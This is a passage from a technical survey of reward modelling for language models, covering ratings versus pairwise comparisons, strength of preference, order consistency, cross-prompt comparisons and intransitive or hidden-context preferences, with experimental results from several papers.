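Comparisons alone still don't determine what a 7 means. The researchers therefore add labels of "bad", "normal" and "good", and train the model to score responses with these labels in the ranges 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. The scores can then distinguish a pair of bad responses from a pair of good ones. This assumes that annotators share broad categories of quality, but it doesn't require them to agree on nine levels.

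On a set of role-playing prompts, a plain Bradley-Terry model picked the better response 70.4% of the time. Adding a margin raised this to 71.0%, the nine-grade model reached 71.3%, and quality labels raised it to 72.1%. On general benchmarks, the labels improved some results and worsened others. An AI judge produced most of the general labels with only simple human correction, and the researchers suspect this introduced errors.

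### Ratings and comparisons on matched data

Researchers struggled to tell whether ratings or comparisons train better reward models, because public datasets usually contained only one of the two. A difference between two reward models could come from the prompts, the responses or the care taken by the annotators. Early attempts by Wang and colleagues to turn ratings into comparisons also gave poor results, so a fair test needed judgements collected in both forms.

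For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators first rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. They then gave a graded comparison, or said that neither response was valid, and explained their choice. Three to five people usually judged each pair. The researchers removed 10% of pairs because even the three closest grades were far apart, and another 22% because the average grade rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs, of which they used 6,766 for training.

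They trained all the reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

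The last method moves the model's weights further in the direction they took during the second stage of training. It had the highest score on the public leaderboard in October 2024.

Regression beat the plain comparison model by 1.5 points, but led the scaled one by only 0.3. With 2,985 test pairs, an accuracy of 93% has a standard error of about half a point, so the smaller difference could be chance. The researchers also picked each model's best result from up to four saved versions by RewardBench score, and this selection favours methods whose results vary more. They concluded that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little as long as training uses the strength of preference. The margin loss did not improve on the plain one, which suggests that how developers use strength matters too.

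The combined model gives the best evidence that ratings and comparisons contain different information. Training the regression model further on the annotators' comparisons raised its score from 93.0 to 93.7, while training it on comparisons the researchers had derived from the ratings gave 92.9. The difference was larger when they trained chatbots directly with DPO. On Arena-Hard, the annotators' comparisons gave a score of 52.8, while the derived ones gave 47.7. These results favour collecting comparisons, perhaps along with ratings, over collecting ratings alone.

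Using strength of preference in training made almost no difference to the chatbots' Arena-Hard scores. Those trained with plain, margin and scaled versions of DPO scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with a margin of error of nearly three points.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

RewardBench scores are now a poor guide to which method is better. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* excludes the benchmark from one of its averages because of known data contamination, meaning that training data included test material. A lead on RewardBench also may not carry over to other benchmarks. In the paper's results, NVIDIA's older regression model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, beat a Bradley-Terry model from DeepSeek by 92.0 to 81.7 on RewardBench, but averaged 63.3 against 64.3 on three other benchmarks. The two models differ in much more than their loss, so neither result settles whether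 ratings are better.

NVIDIA was still using strength of preference in 2025, when Wang and colleagues trained their conventional reward models for HelpSteer3-Preference with the scaled loss. They also trained generative reward models, which write a critique of a response before scoring it. Meta's Llama 3 developers had used strength only to select comparisons for the data. Liu, Pan and colleagues report that the developers collected four grades, treated the top two as equal and discarded comparisons with the lower two.

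In the newer experiments, human grades of strength bring small gains. They added 0.6 points in *ResponseRank*, while a margin added 0.6 to 1.5 points on the role-playing prompts. These gains may be worth having if annotators can grade strength in a few extra seconds. The gains are much smaller than the argument about medical errors might suggest, but most of these tests only count how often a model picks the better of two responses. A model could learn that the medical error matters far more than the style improvement without getting any more pairs right.

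### When ratings and choices disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings and comparisons separately, which shows more clearly how the format affects people's judgements. The researchers used Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot, to write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. People and GPT-3.5 rated single responses from 1 to 7 and compared pairs of responses, with ties allowed. The researchers then checked whether the response with the higher rating had also won the comparison.

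| | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and comparisons disagreed on nearly 60% of pairs, mostly because one produced a tie and the other didn't. Direct contradictions were much rarer, but agreement was still low. If the two formats had been unrelated, they would still have agreed on about 33% of the pairs judged by humans and 38% of those judged by GPT-3.5, given the same overall numbers of ties and wins.

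Some of the disagreement is noise. An annotator's rating of a response differed by about one point from the average rating of three other annotators, and annotators' comparisons matched the majority only 63% of the time, even with half credit when only one side called a tie. But the format may also have changed what people paid attention to. In one example, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the responses separately gave the denser one a lower score for not following the instructions.

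Ratings and comparisons agreed much better in HelpSteer2-Preference, where the difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the graded comparison. The annotators rated both responses and then compared them in the same task, so they may have tried to be consistent. The researchers had also removed outlying judgements. Collecting ratings and comparisons together may therefore give a developer cleaner data but less independent evidence.

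Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, they generated 64 responses and used each reward model to pick the best. They measured how often the picks beat responses from an older OpenAI model. When people judged by comparison, picks from the comparison-trained model won 45.1% of the time and those from the rating-trained model 39.2%, against 33.9% for a random response. When people used ratings, the comparison-trained model's picks had a win rate 4.3 points higher than a random response, and the rating-trained model's picks 5.0 points higher.

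The comparison-trained model was clearly ahead in one evaluation and slightly behind in the other. The small deficit could be chance, but the difference between the two results is large enough to show that the evaluation format matters. The chatbot and the AI judge are both long out of date, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to current systems. But a developer who trains and tests with the same kind of judgement may still overestimate its benefit.

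### How much of the annotator's scale returns

Supporters of plain comparisons can object that grades bring back the personal scales that comparisons were meant to remove. This is true of ratings of single responses but only partly true of graded comparisons. In a graded comparison, an annotator's offset cancels, as it does in a plain choice, so a generous annotator has no reason to report larger differences than a severe one. The annotator's slope, which multiplies the difference in quality, does not cancel, and it affects the recorded grade. Suppose a cautious annotator with a slope of 0.5 judges a pair whose qualities differ by 3, and an expressive one with a slope of 1 judges a pair whose qualities differ by 2. Their impressions are 1.5 and 2, so the smaller difference gets the higher grade, although both annotators still choose the right winner.

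Annotators' slopes also have some effect on plain choices. If two annotators' impressions are equally noisy, the one with the smaller slope will choose the worse response more often, which shrinks the score gaps that a Bradley-Terry model infers. The effect on grades is more direct, because even a single grade can reflect the annotator's personal scale.

Some evidence suggests that the problem is real. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement on the raw grades was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers removed outliers and unclear cases, but removing disagreement is bound to raise agreement. Slopes could also explain why one of NVIDIA's two vendors used the middle of the scale more than the other, although the vendors' prompts also differed.

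Developers can correct for differences in slope between annotators. Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. As with standardised ratings, this works only if annotators judge similar mixtures of items. *ResponseRank* avoids this assumption by ranking preferences only within each annotator's judgements, but it gets no information about strength from an annotator who gives every pair the same grade. Developers could also let the boundaries in Afsharrad and colleagues' model differ between annotators, if each annotator judged enough pairs to estimate them.

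None of these corrections can recover how good two responses are in absolute terms, because comparing them cancels out any quality or fault they share, along with the annotator's generosity. Ratings keep that information, but they also keep the differences in generosity between annotators. A simpler option is to let annotators reject both responses, which only requires them to agree on the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. NVIDIA's annotators could do this for HelpSteer2-Preference, but the researchers excluded those judgements from the data.

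## The case that only the order of responses matters

Strength of preference is worth collecting only if a developer needs to know the size of the gaps between scores. A developer who generates several responses to a prompt and shows the user the highest-scoring one doesn't need this, because scores of 0, 1 and 2 select the same response as scores of 0, 1 and 10. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue from this in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. In their view, the Bradley-Terry model is one option among several and does more than is needed.

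### What order consistency requires

Write r for a response's true reward and r̂ for its score. The order is right if, for any two responses,

(r̂_1 − r̂_2) · (r_1 − r_2) > 0

The product is positive when both differences have the same sign. Any strictly increasing function of the true rewards, such as their cubes, meets this condition.

Nobody observes true rewards, so a developer can only check the order of responses against annotators' choices. Sun and colleagues define order consistency as the probability that a reward model's scores put two responses in the same order as an annotator does. They assume an annotator picks the truly better response with a probability that rises from 50% towards 100% as the gap in true reward widens. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which this probability follows the logistic function. If annotators are right more often than wrong on every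 pair, then with unlimited data the order that matches the most choices is the true order.

The guarantee for a real reward model is much weaker. Sun and colleagues prove that a model which nearly always matches the annotators also nearly always matches the true order. But their bound guarantees the right order on 95% of pairs only if the model matches more than 99.9% of annotators' choices. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so no reward model could get close to that. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a method learns the right order in practice.

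### Two ways to learn an order

In a Bradley-Terry reward model, swapping two responses flips the sign of the score gap, so the model can't predict that each is preferred to the other. It predicts a probability above 50% for the recorded choice exactly when the chosen response has the higher score. Training also pushes the scores toward the recorded order. Every misordered pair has a loss of at least 0.69, the loss at a gap of zero, so an average loss of 0.2 means at most 29% of training pairs are in the wrong order.

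Sun and colleagues instead propose an ordinary classifier that scores one response at a time. A developer splits each comparison into two examples, labels the chosen response "won" and the rejected one "lost", and trains the classifier to predict the label from the prompt and response. The score is the predicted log-odds of "won". If the classifier gets both labels right, the scores put the pair in the right order. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this method works with any standard classifier, including ones built from decision trees.

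If responses A, B and C from the earlier example, with strengths 6, 2 and 1, are each compared with the other two equally often, A wins 80% of its comparisons, B wins 46% and C wins 24%. The log-odds of these shares are 1.41, −0.17 and −1.16. Their order is right, but the gaps between them are 1.58 and 1.00, whereas the Bradley-Terry gaps are 1.10 and 0.69.

The classifier can get the order wrong if responses face different opponents. Suppose A has strength 6 and is only compared with a response of strength 12, while B has strength 2 and is only compared with C, which has strength 1. A then wins 33% of the time and B wins 67%, so the classifier scores B higher, although A is three times as strong. Sun and colleagues prove that the classifier's log-odds are at least the Bradley-Terry score minus a constant, but this lower bound doesn't guarantee the right order. The order is right if all responses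 face the same mix of opponents, because a better response beats each opponent more often. Random pairs of responses from one model to one prompt come close to meeting this condition, but datasets that match strong models with other strong models may not.

### Experiments with simulated annotators

Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs. They used six language models: two sizes of Google's Gemma and one of Meta's Llama 3, each with and without extra training on example answers. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Each reward model was a small neural network or a set of decision trees that took in a fixed numerical summary of the prompt and response, so the runs needed little compute.

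The researchers used a released reward model, which they call the golden reward model, in place of annotators. They added noise to its labels so that between 5% and 38% of them were wrong. To test a trained reward model, they used it to select the best of 500 responses to each new prompt, then scored the selected response with the golden model.

The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier. But the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. With noisy labels, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. In an online summary, Sun, Shen and Ton more cautiously describe the classifiers' performance as "comparable" in most experiments.

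These results are not evidence against the Bradley-Terry assumption, because the researchers generated the noise with a logistic function of the true gap, so the assumption held by construction at every noise level. The classifiers may simply be easier to fit when labels are unreliable. The simulation also left out the systematic errors that real annotators make, such as favouring long responses. Picking the best of 500 depends only on order, so the test could not measure whether a method got the gaps right.

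### Comparisons across prompts

Neither method requires the two responses in a comparison to answer the same prompt. An annotator could see a response about photosynthesis and a response about the South African president, each with its prompt, and choose the better one. Sun and colleagues liken the usual practice of comparing responses to the same prompt to football leagues that only hold matches within one city. Such matches rank the players in each city but give little information about how players in different cities compare. Comparisons across prompts would supply that information and identify the constant for each prompt, which same-prompt comparisons cannot do.

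Comparing responses to different prompts may also produce more accurate labels. Two responses from the same model to the same prompt are often similar in quality, which makes it hard to pick the better one. Suppose the true rewards of responses to a prompt are normally distributed and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the standard deviation is 1, annotators pick the better of two random responses 67.5% of the time, and if it is 2, 77.8%. Pairing responses to different prompts widens the average gap in reward, and Sun and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions this raises the share of correct labels.

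In their experiments, reward models trained on 40,000 comparisons across prompts picked better responses than models trained on the same number within prompts. The benefit was largest when the responses to each prompt were alike. The researchers generated ten responses per prompt and compared the two that the golden model ranked in the middle. Training on these pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, while training on comparisons across prompts worked well. The advantage of comparing across prompts shrank when they used the best and worst of the ten instead. Randomly chosen pairs differed about as little as the middle-ranked pairs, so comparisons within prompts are probably usually at a disadvantage.

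Comparing responses to different prompts may be much harder for human annotators than for the golden model, which gives every response a number. A person choosing between a decent poem and a correct sum may end up judging which prompt was easier. If the golden model itself learned from comparisons within prompts, its comparisons across prompts also depend partly on a constant for each prompt that its training left arbitrary.

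A comparison can also be uninformative because the gap in scores is too wide. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) point out in *Reviving The Classics* that a match between a chess champion and a beginner reveals little about either. They measure how much information a comparison adds about the weights by multiplying the squared difference in the responses' features by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the first response wins. With a single feature whose weight is 1, this comes to 0.20 at a score gap of 1, peaks at 0.44 near a gap of 2.4, and falls to 0.09 at a gap of 6. The most informative comparisons therefore have a likely but not certain winner. Shen and colleagues still found that allowing comparisons across prompts made labelling considerably more efficient, provided that the developer selected the pairs with a measure of this kind.

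### Where training depends on the gaps

The order of responses is enough for picking the best one, but in reinforcement learning, two reward models with identical order consistency can lead to very different chatbots. If a starting policy is equally likely to write each of three responses and the penalty weight τ is 1, a reward model that scores them 0, 1 and 2 gives a best policy that writes the top response 67% of the time. With scores of 0, 1 and 10, the best policy writes it 99.98% of the time.

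Gaps between scores also affect how fast a policy learns. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is slow when the responses a policy is likely to write all have nearly the same score. A reward model could rank those responses perfectly but with gaps of only 0.01, and give high scores only to responses the policy almost never produces. They measure the spread as the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses, after putting all reward models on a common scale.

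An experiment tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with an existing reward model as the true reward. The table shows four of the seven reward functions used.

| Reward function | Pairs of the policy's responses in the right order | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own responses | 66% | 0.63 |
| Trained on other models' responses | 59% | 0.31 |
| True reward | 100% | 0.26 |
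| True reward with compressed gaps | 100% | 0.11 |

The compressed version kept the responses in the same order, yet the true reward rose significantly more slowly under it than under less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, progress stalled sooner under the imperfect model, and the true reward could start to fall as the policy exploited the model's errors. Razin and colleagues used a training algorithm that doesn't rescale the scores for each prompt. The original version of Group Relative Policy Optimization does rescale them, so it should be less affected by small gaps between scores.

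Even so, Bradley-Terry gaps may not be the right ones for training. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers two responses that beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. People would hardly notice the difference, but with τ at 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by about 10. The researchers instead train on the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference, which multiplies the odds by only 1.01. This kept the order of responses and gave better results for the same amount of drift from the starting model.

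A developer can also deliberately discard the gaps between scores. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each score with its rank among the starting model's responses to the prompt, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. In the example, both sets of scores become three values a third apart, so the best policy writes the top response 45% of the time in either case. Training can therefore rely on order alone, but the developer then chooses the spacing, which no longer reflects how consistently people prefer one response to another.

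### What the usual fit recovers

So far the argument has assumed that each response has a true reward. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, drop this assumption and start from the data, a collection of prompts that each come with a chosen and a rejected response. For any pair that appears in the data, they ask how often each response is the chosen one. If P(x, y, y′) is the probability that a random entry has prompt x, chosen response y and rejected response y′, then the share of choices in favour of y is

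ω(y over y′) = P(x, y, y′) / [P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)]

These shares make up the conditional preference distribution, which exists whether or not the responses have true rewards.

Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce all the shares exactly when there is a positive function h such that

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

The score is then the logarithm of h. This factorisation condition is Good's rule about multiplying odds, restated for a dataset. It can fail only where comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and A with C.

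One way to satisfy the condition is to draw the chosen and rejected responses independently. Suppose the chosen response is A, B or C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the rejected one is A, B or C with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. A is chosen over B with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and B over A with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the odds favour A by 3 to 1. Each response's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its chosen probability to its rejected probability, which gives 1.10 for A, 0 for B and −1.61 for C.

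Good and bad responses are independent when developers take the good ones from a strong model and the bad ones from a weak model without asking anyone to compare them. The Bradley-Terry model then fits perfectly, but its scores measure how typical a response is of the strong model, including traits unrelated to quality. If someone instead writes each good response by editing a bad one, the two are not independent. Pukdee and colleagues treat this dependence as a warning sign that the Bradley-Terry model may not fit, but it isn't proof, because data with related winners and losers can also produce win shares that match the model.

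When no scores fit exactly, the usual training loss finds the closest ones. Pukdee and colleagues show that it equals a constant plus a multiple of

average of [ω ln(ω/p) + (1 − ω) ln((1 − ω)/(1 − p))]

where p is the model's predicted share. The expression in brackets is the KL divergence between the actual and predicted shares. It is zero when they match and grows as they move apart. The average gives each pair a weight in proportion to how often it appears in the data.

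The weights can determine which response ranks first. In the table, a majority prefers A to each of the others, but B beats C by a much larger margin than A does.

| Pair | Actual share for the first response | Fit when all pairs are equally common | Fit when A meets B ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55% | 43% | 53% |
| B and C | 90% | 78% | 74% |
| A and C | 60% | 72% | 76% |

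With equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted model ranks B above A, although the majority prefers A. It ranks A first only when comparisons of A with B dominate the data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses the developer sampled. So the model isn't guaranteed to be order consistent. Sun and colleagues' assumption rules this example out, because A and C would have the widest true gap and should produce the clearest majority.

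More data doesn't correct a poor fit. Pukdee and colleagues created artificial preferences that no set of scores could reproduce and trained on up to 131,072 comparisons. The scores kept approaching the closest Bradley-Terry model, but the predicted shares were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for preferences that did fit.

### How much data the order takes

A reward model orders a pair of responses correctly whenever the error in its score gap is smaller than the true gap. An error of 0.3 can reverse a true gap of 0.2 but not a gap of 1. Pukdee and colleagues call the size of the true gap the margin, which is different from the margins that developers subtract in the training loss.

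How large the errors are depends on connectivity. Suppose annotators compare many responses within group 1 and many within group 2, but only one pair links the groups. Raising every score in group 2 by the same amount changes only one of the gaps in the training data, so the data hardly constrain how the groups compare. Pukdee and colleagues generalise this idea from comparison graphs to neural networks. They look for two score functions that disagree as little as possible on the training pairs relative to their disagreement on the responses that matter in use. The smallest such ratio is the connectivity. For any gap size k, they prove with high probability that

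share of pairs in the right order ≥ share with a true gap of at least k − D · complexity / (k² · connectivity)

D is a constant. The complexity term grows with the range of functions the reward model can represent and shrinks with more comparisons. Halving the connectivity doubles the subtracted term, and halving k quadruples it.

An experiment with 16 artificial items shows that the gaps between true scores matter even to someone who only wants the order. It used one set of true scores and a second set with the same order but equal spacing. Networks trained on comparisons generated from the equally spaced scores learned the order more accurately, mostly because they made fewer mistakes on the pairs that were closest together in the original set. The difference was largest with few comparisons and faded as the data grew.

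In another experiment, the researchers kept the scores fixed and changed which responses appeared as losers. When almost all the losers were very bad, or almost all were very good, connectivity fell and accuracy was poor. But high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, and choosing losers to maximise connectivity helped only when the true gaps were already wide.

Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, with labels from another reward model.

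| Training data | Average score gap | Connectivity (× 10,000) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The model trained on SHP, which has the highest connectivity, beat the two trained on the more safety-focused datasets despite SHP's smaller gaps. This fits the theory, but four datasets are too few to establish much. The model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF was slightly more accurate than the one trained on HH-RLHF, even though PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity. UltraFeedback may have come first because the test used the same kind of data. The connectivity estimates are also puzzling, because training data with the same distribution as the test data has a connectivity of 1 by definition, yet UltraFeedback's estimate against its own test set is about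 0.0009. The estimates may contain a lot of sampling noise, since they were made with thousands of features and limited data.

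## The case that no single score can represent the preferences

A reward model can rank responses correctly only if the preferences it learns from put them in a consistent order. Suppose three annotators judge responses A, B and C to the same prompt. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

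| Pair | Votes | Log-odds | Actual share | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2–1 | 0.69 | 67% | 50% |
| B over C | 2–1 | 0.69 | 67% | 50% |
| C over A | 2–1 | 0.69 | 67% | 50% |

For the scores to match these votes, A's would have to be ln 2, or about 0.69, above B's, B's the same amount above C's, and C's the same amount above A's. The gaps must add up to zero, because going round the circle brings us back to the score we started from, but the log-odds add up to 3·ln 2, about 2.08. Each response wins three of its six votes, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score, as it would if every annotator thought the responses equally good.

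### How cycles arise

Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C always means preferring A to C. The group's preferences above are intransitive, although each member's are transitive. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox, and *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* points out that it can affect preference data pooled from many people.

One person can produce a cycle too. An annotator might pick the response with fewer errors, unless the difference is only one error, and then pick the shorter response. Suppose response A has no errors and 300 words, B has one error and 200 words, and C has two errors and 100 words. The annotator prefers B to A and C to B because they are shorter, but A to C because it has fewer errors. Psychologists have reported cycles in people's choices since Amos Tversky's work in 1969, though *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons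 data* (2024) notes a long debate about how common they are. They are hard to count because random choices also produce cycles. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the three pairs would produce one a quarter of the time.

AI judges also produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 on long answers to questions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a language model may switch between several coherent orderings, and recovers them by fitting several sets of Bradley-Terry scores at once.

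When preferences form a cycle, the fitted order depends on how often each pair is compared. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves this for Elo ratings. In the previous section's example with three annotators, the order is A, C, B if A and B are compared ten times as often as each of the other pairs, and B, A, C if B and C are.

### Votes that hide what is at stake

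Disagreement can cause trouble even without a cycle. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judgement but is not given to the reward model, such as who the annotator was. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to American colleges. The company asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families pay for college. Most users have richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

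Suppose that reading about the grant makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20% better off by 10. Mentioning it raises the average value by 1.2 units, but the response that mentions it loses the vote by 80 to 20, so its Bradley-Terry score is 1.39 lower than that of the response that doesn't. The scores fit the votes perfectly but leave out how much the minority gains, much as plain choices left out the importance of the medical error in Whitfill and Slocum's example. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always rank responses by their average value from comparisons alone.

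If all pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry model's scores rank responses by their average win rate against the others, which is a voting rule called the Borda count. This gives annotators a reason to lie. Someone who likes A best, B second and C least can help A by voting for C over B, because that takes a win away from A's closest rival.

Hidden context is sometimes harmless. If it adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every response, independently for each, then under mild conditions the scores rank responses by their average value. The grant breaks this condition because users disagree about it much more than about other content.

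### Differences that annotators fail to notice

Xing shows that cycles can appear even if all annotators would agree on the quality of every response after careful thought. They only need to notice some differences more easily than others. In Xing's model,

log-odds of choosing the first response = default + attention × true gap

The true gap is the difference in quality that annotators would see if they took in all the relevant information. Attention is a number, zero or higher, that measures how much of this difference affects the choice. The default is a pull towards one response regardless of the gap, for example because of its position or familiar format. The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only while it is worth the effort. In the theory, attention is 1 divided by the cost of information. Xing uses the formula as a simplified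 model that the theory motivates but does not strictly imply.

Two pairs can then be equally hard to judge for opposite reasons. The defaults in this table are zero.

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | Share choosing the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Hard because close | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Hard because hidden | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% |

In the second row, the two responses are almost equally good. In the third, one is much better, but the difference is hard to spot. The worse response might be a fluent answer that contains a subtle but dangerous mistake. The Bradley-Terry model fits a gap of 0.2 to both pairs. Xing argues that this is a serious problem for AI safety, because the mistakes that matter most may be the ones people overlook.

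Collecting more votes helps only up to a point. For a 95% chance that the majority picks the better response, the easy pair needs three votes and the hidden pair needs about 270. Xing proves that when attention is low, the number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of attention, so halving attention roughly quadruples it. Even with thousands of votes, the estimated gap for the hidden pair would be 0.2, since choices alone cannot separate attention from the true gap. A default of 0.3 in favour of the worse response would make the majority wrong.

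Other measurements, such as response times, might distinguish the two cases. Xing analysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gaps were known. The effect of a given gap on people's choices differed by a factor of six between the least and most sensitive participants. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap, so response times contained information about the size of the gap that a single choice did not. It isn't clear that this would work for hidden mistakes in text, because an annotator who never notices the mistake may take just as long as they would to choose between two equally good answers.

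### What the fitted scores discard

Xing's test for whether single scores can fit a set of preferences exactly is Good's rule expressed in log-odds. We add up the log-odds around every cycle in the comparison graph, reversing the sign for any link we follow backwards, and the scores exist if and only if every sum is zero. The sums are zero if attention is the same for all pairs and there are no defaults, because the log-odds are then the true gaps multiplied by a constant. When attention differs between pairs, the sums are generally not zero.

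Xing's main example has three responses with true qualities of 2, 1 and 0. The table uses one version of it.

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | Actual share for the first response | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |

This could happen if B and C have the same layout, so that C's faults stand out next to B, while A has a different structure and is harder to compare with either. A majority picks the better response in every pair, including A over B, yet the fitted scores put B (1.11) ahead of A (0.98), with C at 0. If each pair is compared equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons because it beats C so easily, while A wins 60%.

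The log-odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. Xing shows that when log-odds are small, the gaps between Bradley-Terry scores are a least-squares fit to the log-odds, with more weight on common pairs. In a triangle with equally common pairs, this means subtracting a third of the sum, 0.67, from each log-odds. The gap from A to B becomes 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27, and from B to C, 2.0 − 0.67 = 1.33. The scores are then 1.07 for A, 1.33 for B and 0 for C. These differ slightly from the exact fit because 2.0 is not a small log-odds, but the order is the same.

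The model removes the cyclic part of the preferences. This part makes up 31% of the total squared log-odds in this example and 100% in the one with three annotators, where subtracting 0.69 from the log-odds of each link leaves zero. Xing's formula puts the information lost per comparison at about one eighth of the average squared cyclic part. For the three annotators, this gives 0.087 bits, compared with an exact value of 0.082.

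### A test on Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. The dataset has 57,477 comparisons of 64 chatbots. Xing removed ties, which were 31% of the votes, and pairs of chatbots with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest connected group, which had 32 chatbots, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds. Some of this is bound to be noise, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets from the fitted Bradley-Terry model. Their cyclic share averaged 2.5%, and few reached 4.2% (p = 0.008).

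The result is strong evidence that single scores don't describe these votes exactly, but they come close. After allowing for noise, they lose about 0.0013 bits per comparison, roughly a sixtieth of the loss in the example with three annotators. Predicting an even split when the true share is 52% would lose about as much. The errors on a few pairs could still be larger than this average.

The p-value depends somewhat on which votes are included. It is 0.008 with a minimum of either 100 or 200 votes per pair, but 0.046 with a minimum of 50. Counting ties as half-wins raises it to 0.06. Xing suggests that ties contain little information and dilute the evidence for cycles.

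Xing is also cautious about the cause of the cycles, because the votes pool different people and prompts, which can create cycles without any lapse of attention, and because the website chose which chatbots to compare. In a breakdown by topic, the cyclic share was highest for coding, at 8.1% compared with the 4.5% expected from noise, but this could be chance (p = 0.088). The share was lower for creative prompts, and mathematical prompts showed no excess over noise. Xing reads this order as weak support for the attention model, because code is hard to evaluate. But mathematical answers are often hard to check too, so the lack of an excess there counts slightly against the model.

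This test compares whole chatbots, whereas a reward model scores individual responses. A chatbot's win rate is an average over many prompts, and averaging could create cycles or hide them. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often responses to a single prompt form a cycle.

### Models that compare two responses directly

A developer who wants to keep the cyclic part of the preferences can train a pairwise preference model, which reads the prompt and both responses and predicts which one annotators prefer. Such a model can learn that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But comparing every pair among 64 responses takes 2,016 predictions, whereas a reward model needs only 64 scores. The prediction can also change when the two responses swap places. Developers shuffle the order during training, but *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that this doesn't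 remove the problem.

Their alternative, the general preference model, gives each response a list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version there are two, u and v, and the log-odds that response i beats response j are

u_i · v_j − v_i · u_j

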